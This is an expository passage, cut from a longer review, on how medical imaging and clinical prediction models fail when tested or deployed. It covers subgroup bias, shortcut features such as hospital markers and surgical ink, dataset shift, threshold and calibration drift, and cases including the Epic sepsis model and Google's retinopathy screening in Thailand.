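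This is good evidence that a model can avoid the drain problem, but weaker evidence that the program doesn't fail dangerously on some group of patients. Only 65 simple and 39 tension cases had no drain, and the test patients came from the same population as the training patients. The researchers compared AUCs rather than sensitivities at the operating point, and the hip-fracture results show how much that can hide. They also compared each group with the whole test set, which included that group, so any difference would have looked smaller than in a comparison with the remaining patients.

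Annalise.ai, the developer, funded the study, and nine of its eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was also an author and declared no competing interests. Seah and colleagues think the detailed training labels made the program resilient. They point out that the largest drop came from being upright, the only one of the four characteristics not among the 124 labelled findings. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by training a second model without the extra labels.

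### Small groups and many comparisons

Chance alone produces gaps in measured performance between groups of patients. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of four groups, and the test set has 50 diseased patients per group. The highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by nearly 9 percentage points on average. With 1,000 diseased patients per group, the average gap shrinks to about 2 points.

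Testing many groups makes false findings more likely. If researchers run independent tests on 20 groups for which the model is equally good, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each group to 0.25%. This reduces false findings but makes a real weakness in a small group harder to confirm. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, because a group picked for its unusual score tends to look significant. It makes more sense to check a surprising score on new cases from that group.

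Counting repeated images of the same patient as independent can also make chance differences between groups look real. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) randomly shuffled the recorded race of patients in a large set of chest X-rays, so that any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. A test that counted every image as independent still found a difference in false-alarm rates 52% of the time, before any correction for multiple comparisons. A test that kept each patient's images together found one 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

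### Differences by sex, age and race

Hospitals often record a patient's sex, age and race, so these groups are easier to check than unlabelled subtypes, but developers seldom report results for them. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved in the US in which fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues drew wide attention to this issue with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labels healthy. In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. In another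 collection, the rates were highest among men and people over 80, but the figure for the over-80s came from only 37 samples.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the models might not be the cause of the different error rates. The groups differed in age and in how often they had disease, so a single threshold could produce different error rates even if the signs of disease were the same in everyone. The labels were also a problem, because software had extracted them from doctors' reports. If doctors had overlooked disease more often in one group, the test would mark a model right for repeating their mistakes and wrong for spotting the disease they missed. Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that this kind of test could not settle whether the models were fair.

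Later work suggests that much of the difference by race arises when a threshold converts a model's scores into yes-or-no results. Sutariya and Petersen also found a racial gap in specificity for the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR, but no significant gap in AUC. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC, but false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital, and 6 at the second.

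When a model scores one group higher, a shared threshold gives that group more false alarms and fewer missed cases. For example, among White patients under 40 at the Boston hospital, the typical model detected 70% of findings and raised false alarms on 28% of X-rays without the finding. Among Hispanic or Latino patients of the same age there, it detected 50% and raised false alarms on 13%. However, racial differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant at either hospital as a whole.

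Pooling patients from different hospitals can create misleading gaps between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUC, probably because the hospitals had different mixes of patients. A real gap can also exist when a test finds no significant difference. At the Boston hospital, the typical AUC gap was 0.060, but the test would usually have detected only gaps above 0.082. For age, however, 64 models showed significant AUC differences within hospitals, and changing the threshold would not fix them.

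Developers could set a separate threshold for each group, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected that small groups provide too little data to choose a threshold accurately, that the number of groups grows quickly when sex, age and race are combined, and that people do not always report their race consistently. Until someone corrects the threshold, the extra errors still affect patients, even if the model ranks cases equally well in every group.

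A model that matches doctors on average can still have larger gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports, on 666 X-rays. It performed about as well as radiologists or better on three findings, but its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' rates did. Some of that difference may come from the researchers' use of a single threshold for each finding.

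A model may be weakest on patients who share an imaging finding rather than a demographic trait. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern of tissue, in breast X-rays, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Race was not significantly associated with missed findings, so an audit by race alone would not have found the problem.

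## Right answers reached through misleading features

A classifier can give the right answer because of something in the image that is not a sign of the disease, as the collapsed-lung model probably did with chest drains. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut can fail when a new hospital uses the model, and an ordinary test score does not show this risk.

### Why a random split cannot expose a shortcut

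Suppose a small metal marker appears in 90% of a hospital's X-rays of diseased patients and 10% of its X-rays of healthy ones, perhaps because the wards with the sickest patients use their own equipment. Developers collect 4,000 X-rays, half from diseased patients, and randomly assign half to training and half to testing. The random split gives both halves nearly the same pattern. Among the 1,000 diseased cases in the test half, the share with the marker will almost always be between 88% and 92%.

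A model that reports disease whenever it sees the marker will therefore do well on the test. At a new hospital, where the marker appears in 10% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, the same model cannot distinguish the two groups.

| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases with the marker, of 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy cases with the marker, of 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
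| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |

If only 5% of the new hospital's patients had the disease, accuracy would be 86%, which looks like a small drop, even though the model would miss nine in ten diseased patients. Separating the two halves by patient would not reveal the problem, nor would collecting more X-rays from the original hospital.

Adding a genuine sign of the disease does not necessarily help. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of diseased cases and 20% of healthy ones, independently of the marker. At the original hospital, seeing the marker multiplies the odds of disease by 9 (90% / 10%), and seeing the shadow multiplies them by 4. The absence of either divides the odds by the same factor. If half the patients are diseased, the odds of disease are 9 to 4 for an X-ray with the marker but no shadow, and 4 to 9 for one with the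 shadow but no marker. A model that combines the two perfectly, and reports disease when it is more likely than not, therefore gives the same answers as one that uses only the marker. A model that used only the shadow would score 80% at both hospitals, but a developer comparing test scores at the original hospital would reject it because the marker alone scores 90% there.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed that models can depend on misleading features even in easy tasks. They analysed simple classifiers mathematically and traced this dependence to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a misleading correlation creates in the training data.

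### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

In a real example, the misleading feature was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

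A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out cases from the two combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai cases alone and 0.733 on the NIH cases alone. The combined figure was higher because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and only 20% of those without. For a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

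Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that radiographers place on patients to mark left and right, but did not need them, because most regions of the image were enough on their own.

To test whether the pneumonia models were using this information, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

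| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the internal test, with no matching gain in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used a shortcut, because the internal score changed when the researchers changed the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. It is less certain how much performance the model lost in Indiana, if any, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

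A model developed for just one hospital can still rely on misleading features. Another network correctly identified whether each portable X-ray tested came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

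### Surgical ink around moles

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affected a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

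| | Without ink | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| False alarms, of 107 harmless moles | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Since each mole served as its own comparison, differences between patients cannot explain the change. The AUC fell by only 0.047, so reporting it alone would have made the problem look minor. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the training images, but they did not test this by retraining the model. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the images without ink, so something else in the surrounding skin, or the size of the mole in the frame, may also have affected the scores.

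This shortcut could have raised the score on an ordinary test set. If only the melanomas had been marked with ink, the classifier would have found all 23 with 17 false alarms, which is better than it did with no ink.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. There were few X-rays of infected patients, so developers often took the positive cases from one source and the negative cases from another. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate these models, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly, and a model can score well by learning to tell the sources apart.

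DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach. Their positive cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and their negative cases came from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. The models did well on held-out cases but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Valencia data, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did much worse on the first dataset.

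The researchers checked some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, which excluded any infected patients in Valencia with no visible signs on their X-rays.

The researchers then edited the images. In one test, they swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. The odds of COVID-19 the model gave rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive cases, also increased the odds.

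Researchers later found shortcuts that are harder to remove. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that COVID-19 models can exploit an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. Every X-ray has some contrast, so a developer can't cover it up like a marker.

Testing at other hospitals exposes shortcuts that work only at the original one. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) evaluates a model on four clinical datasets with 15,097 patients, a much harder test than a random split. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work in many hospitals. Their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital,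 a model can pass an external test without reading the lungs properly.

DeGrave thought doctors had rarely or never used these models to treat patients, partly because they already had laboratory tests for COVID-19. In an interview with Physics World, he and Janizek recommended that every hospital contributing to a dataset supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek said better data made much more difference than a new model design.

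### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Suppose the shadow in the earlier example predicted disease as well as the marker did, appearing in 90% of diseased cases and 10% of healthy ones. A model using only the shadow and a model using only the marker would both score 90% on the test. At the new hospital, the shadow model would find 90% of diseased patients and the marker model 10%. A developer would have no reason to prefer either model based on the test, and chance could determine which one training produces.

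D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The researchers trained ten models to grade eye disease in photographs of the retina and ten to classify skin conditions, varying only the random starting values within each group. The models in each group had similar scores on ordinary tests, but the eye models diverged more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera, and the skin models diverged more when results were compared by skin type. Models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records also differed in how much they depended on the timing of laboratory tests. Larger models first trained on much bigger collections of images had the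 same problem.

The results of a stress test on one model therefore may not apply to another that the same developer trained in the same way. This matters when a company retrains its product and reports unchanged accuracy. It also makes published research harder to check. DeGrave told Physics World that researchers usually share instructions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that the same instructions can produce a range of models.

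### Choosing the model with the best average

A developer might respond by training many models and choosing the one with the highest score, and some evidence supports this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models on photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife in *Accuracy on the Line*, and found that models that did better in one setting generally did better in another. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

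Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a trend across a whole test set can hide the opposite trend in part of it. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether a patient had any abnormal finding, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. Overall, models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about three-quarters of the total, models that were more accurate on the original data tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

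A model can be less accurate than another on three quarters of patients and still be more accurate overall if its gain on the remaining quarter is large enough. For example, if switching models raises accuracy by 15 percentage points on a quarter of the patients and lowers it by 2 points on the others, overall accuracy rises by 2.25 points.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the finding more strongly in MIT's account of the work, Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. She said the model that performs best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The 6% comes from sketches of objects and the 75% from chest X-rays. For tissue slides from two hospitals, the figures were about 25% and 40%.

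Each percentage is the approximate size of the largest subset in which the researchers found a clearly negative correlation between models' scores in the two settings. The top model in one setting did not necessarily come last in the other. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for the images that would make the correlation as negative as possible. A subset can include many images on which the choice of model hardly matters, as long as the overall correlation remains negative, so the 75% is not the share of patients whom the best model would misdiagnose.

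The pattern is still unlikely to be a chance result of the search for images. The researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on others, and the result held when the two groups used different types of network. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero in the images that models most often got wrong. In the chest X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

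Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on images and text but not on the specific task. These models did not show the reversal, and on the chest X-rays the correlation was 0.94. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence that such models avoid shortcuts. Both sets of images might have been unfamiliar to the models, or both might have been in their training data, since many of these datasets are public.

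### What explanations can reveal

A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. These maps have helped expose several shortcuts. In the melanoma study, they linked the false alarms to the ink. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* includes a map showing that a COVID-19 model relied heavily on the letter "R", which usually marks the patient's right side. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted markers, image corners, the diaphragm and sometimes the lungs.

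This kind of map shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not which features it used there. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may have detected an infection or responded to the image's contrast in that area. A bright patch over the lungs could easily reassure a reviewer without good reason. Zech and colleagues also found that clues to the hospital's identity can be spread across the whole X-ray, leaving no single spot to highlight.

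Saliency maps can also be unstable. *Interpretation of neural networks is fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can produce a very different map while the model's prediction stays the same. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may also seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only across many.

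DeGrave and colleagues also used a generative network, which creates images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in ways that matched real signs of COVID-19, but it also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. This method can reveal differences between the two groups of images that a heat map misses, but a classifier might use only some of those differences. The researchers therefore ran the altered images through their classifiers and found that the predictions reliably changed.

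Some shortcuts may have no description that a person would understand. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the images in their subsets, but the answers were unreliable. One suggestion for a collection of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic". They also point out that AI can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features nobody has yet been able to see.

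Explanations are therefore more useful for finding possible shortcuts than for ruling them out. If a saliency map highlights a marker, researchers can change the marker and see whether the output changes, which is much stronger evidence than the map. They still need to test for shortcuts when the map highlights the lungs.

### When a correlate is legitimate evidence

Not every feature outside the diseased tissue is misleading. DeGrave gives the example of a model that detects that a patient is elderly and raises its estimated probability of COVID-19 because the disease is more common at that age. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se". Doctors consider age too, and a model that did not use it could be less accurate.

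One objection to letting a model infer age from an image is that a doctor expects the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. Suppose an elderly patient has a 10% chance of disease before anyone considers age, and being elderly doubles the odds. The correct estimate is about 18%. If the model has already included age and the doctor, not knowing this, doubles the odds again, the estimate becomes about 31%. Entering age as a separate, visible input would let the doctor see that the score already includes it.

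Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a broader version of the objection, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the data as a whole. They reply that relying on such a correlation can still harm the patients for whom it doesn't hold. If most people with a disease are old, a model that uses age may do well on average in every hospital and still miss the disease in young patients.

A correlation can also be reliable but add nothing useful. Zech and colleagues note that a pneumonia model could learn to give higher scores to X-rays from portable scanners, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. That correlation might hold at many hospitals, but the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows how ill the patient is. A model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains is worse. Doctors almost everywhere use these drains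 to treat collapsed lungs, so the model could pass external validation at several hospitals and still miss untreated patients.

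## How clinics and their staff differ from the test conditions

A model can rely on real signs of disease and still fail in a clinic that differs from where developers tested it. The clinic may have an older scanner, sicker patients or a slow internet connection. Patients' safety also depends on how clinic staff use the model's output.

### Five kinds of dataset shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) divides dataset shift into five kinds. In its notation, Z is the patient's real anatomy, X is the image of it and Y is the label. P(Y) describes how common each label is, and P(X given Z) describes the images that a particular anatomy can produce.

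| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients' anatomy, P(Z) | Developers train a brain-tumour model mostly on older patients, and a hospital uses it on younger ones |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | A sepsis model moves from a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis to one where 2% do |
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image, P(X given Z) | A model trained on high-resolution MRI scans meets scans from a weaker machine |
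| Annotation | The label a given image receives, P(Y given X) | Senior radiologists label the scans at one hospital and trainees at another |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body, P(Z given Y) | Tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV often lacks the lung cavities seen in other patients |

Each kind of shift calls for a different remedy. If a hospital knows its own disease rate, developers can correct for a prevalence shift by reweighting cases. After an annotation shift, people may have to relabel the data. Developers cannot correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. A model may remain accurate after a population shift if its training data covered the full range of patients, but its accuracy is not guaranteed for kinds of patients missing from that data.

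Several shifts often happen together. In Castro and colleagues' brain-tumour example, the scanner is new and the patients are younger, with a different mix of tumours.

### How a model can keep its AUC and become unusable

Suppose a classifier's scores for healthy patients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Scores for diseased patients follow N(3,1), and the hospital reports disease above a threshold of 1.5. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients who score above 1.5, is 93%. Specificity is also 93% because the threshold is halfway between the two means.

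The AUC is the chance that a random diseased score is higher than a random healthy one. The diseased score minus the healthy score has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

The hospital then buys a new scanner, and every score falls by 1.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, healthy patients | 0 | −1 |
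| Mean score, diseased patients | 3 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 69% |
| Specificity | 93% | 99% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 diseased patients | 67 | 309 |
| False alarms per 1,000 healthy patients | 67 | 6 |

The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because if 1% of patients have the disease, it rises from 93% to 99% while the number of missed cases more than quadruples. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix the problem completely, but only after someone notices it.

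Staff may also notice a change and misread its cause. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease and the scores are as they were on the old scanner, so the classifier flags about 15% of patients. Then the rate rises to 24%. The disease may have become twice as common, in which case 78% of the flagged patients have it. But a scanner that raised every score by 0.5 would produce the same rate, and only 41% of the flagged patients would have the disease.

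*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method for telling these causes apart. According to the paper, corrections for a change in prevalence assume that nothing else has changed, and corrections for a new scanner fail if the real cause is a change in prevalence.

### Shifted thresholds in breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar with Google's mammography AI. The researchers set its thresholds using older images, mainly from 2016, then ran a silent trial at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared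 with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They used the recall rate as a guide because they did not yet know which women would turn out to have cancer. The live AUC is based on only 73 cancers, too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

Newer equipment probably explains part of the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer machine and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older one from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, and the mix of patients varied from week to week. (A hip-fracture detector also had a shifted threshold when researchers tested it at a new hospital.)

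A shift in the opposite direction, toward lower scores, is more dangerous because missed cancers are harder to notice than extra recalls. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The median score was 10 on Siemens images, 8 on GE images and 3 on Philips images. With the same threshold of 23 for all three makes, the AI found 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips machine.

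Choosing a separate threshold for each machine raised sensitivity on the Philips images to 77.1%, so the threshold was only part of the problem. A company executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the rest. The Philips figures come from 35 cancers, so the original 65.7% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure performance, which tends to overstate it.

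### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, its AUC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 843 of them and missed the other 1,709 (67%). It also raised alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Just 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients it could have helped most.

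*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three external studies of the model and estimated an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate did better, with a pooled AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

Part of the gap for sepsis came from annotation shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Differences between patients also contributed. In another study that Patel and colleagues included, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends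 on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order adds little. The chest drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays caused a similar problem.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that no longer has some of these weaknesses and that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same visits. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86.

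The threshold required to find 60% of sepsis cases still varied widely, with 14 at one health system and 37 at another. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each system, because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model cannot give reliable scores for those patients.

The result also depends on what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently in three Boston-area hospitals and analysed the same 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways:

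- **By patient:** For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one.
- **By prediction:** Every hour, they checked whether each patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

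Doctors and nurses receive alerts throughout a patient's stay, so the hourly analysis is closer to their experience. But its AUC of 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour period. The hospitals in their study had adjusted the model to local data, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version.

### Calibration can decay while the AUC holds

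A model is well calibrated if disease occurs as often as the model predicts. For example, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the disease. Calibration matters whenever doctors use the predicted probability itself, as surgeons do with ADNEX's 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tracks a model that predicts severe tooth loss from answers to a US health survey. From 2016 to 2024, its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. The ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than occurred.

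Hospital models show the same pattern. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death among patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well, but their calibration worsened. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a Polish model for deaths in intensive care also kept its ranking ability on later patients, but its baseline risk became inaccurate.

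One explanation is that better treatment or a change in disease rates can raise or lower everyone's risk by a similar proportion. The model then still ranks patients in almost the same order, but every probability it gives is wrong. The Polish study calls this level drift, and developers can fix it by re-estimating the baseline. In structural drift, individual risk factors become more or less important, so developers have to refit the model.

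These studies show that a hospital checking only the AUC could miss a serious problem, although they involve risk-prediction models rather than image classifiers. They do not show that a loss of calibration is always followed by a fall in AUC. Even checking the AUC takes time, because new patients arrive without confirmed diagnoses.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who typically took one to two weeks to reply about those that looked normal. Google developed a system that could assess the images on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to study how the system was used (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

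Google had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the study. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also needed to upload every image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

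Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports image rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand. These rejections do not appear in a table of true and false results, and test sets often exclude poor-quality images.

Suppose a system detects 95% of disease in the images it accepts but rejects 20% of patients' images. If half of those patients never see the specialist, and the specialist finds all the disease in the other half, the programme detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of disease.

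In a later study of 7,651 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%, so it judged usable images well. The clinics' main difficulties were getting usable images, uploading them and arranging care for patients whose images the system rejected.

Data problems also dominate reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Among 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021, 82% mainly concerned the data going into the device. User errors caused only 7% of events, but 56% of those harmed a patient, compared with 13% of events caused by the device. One mammography product accounted for 69% of the reports, so these percentages may not apply to diagnostic AI in general.

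### Early computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the US approved a computer-aided detection program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were supposed to read the images first, then look at the marks and decide whether to change their assessment. By 2008 radiologists used such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covers 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, so false alarms rose by nearly a third, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain the increase.

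One possible objection is that these radiologists were still learning to use an early product. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high when they used it.

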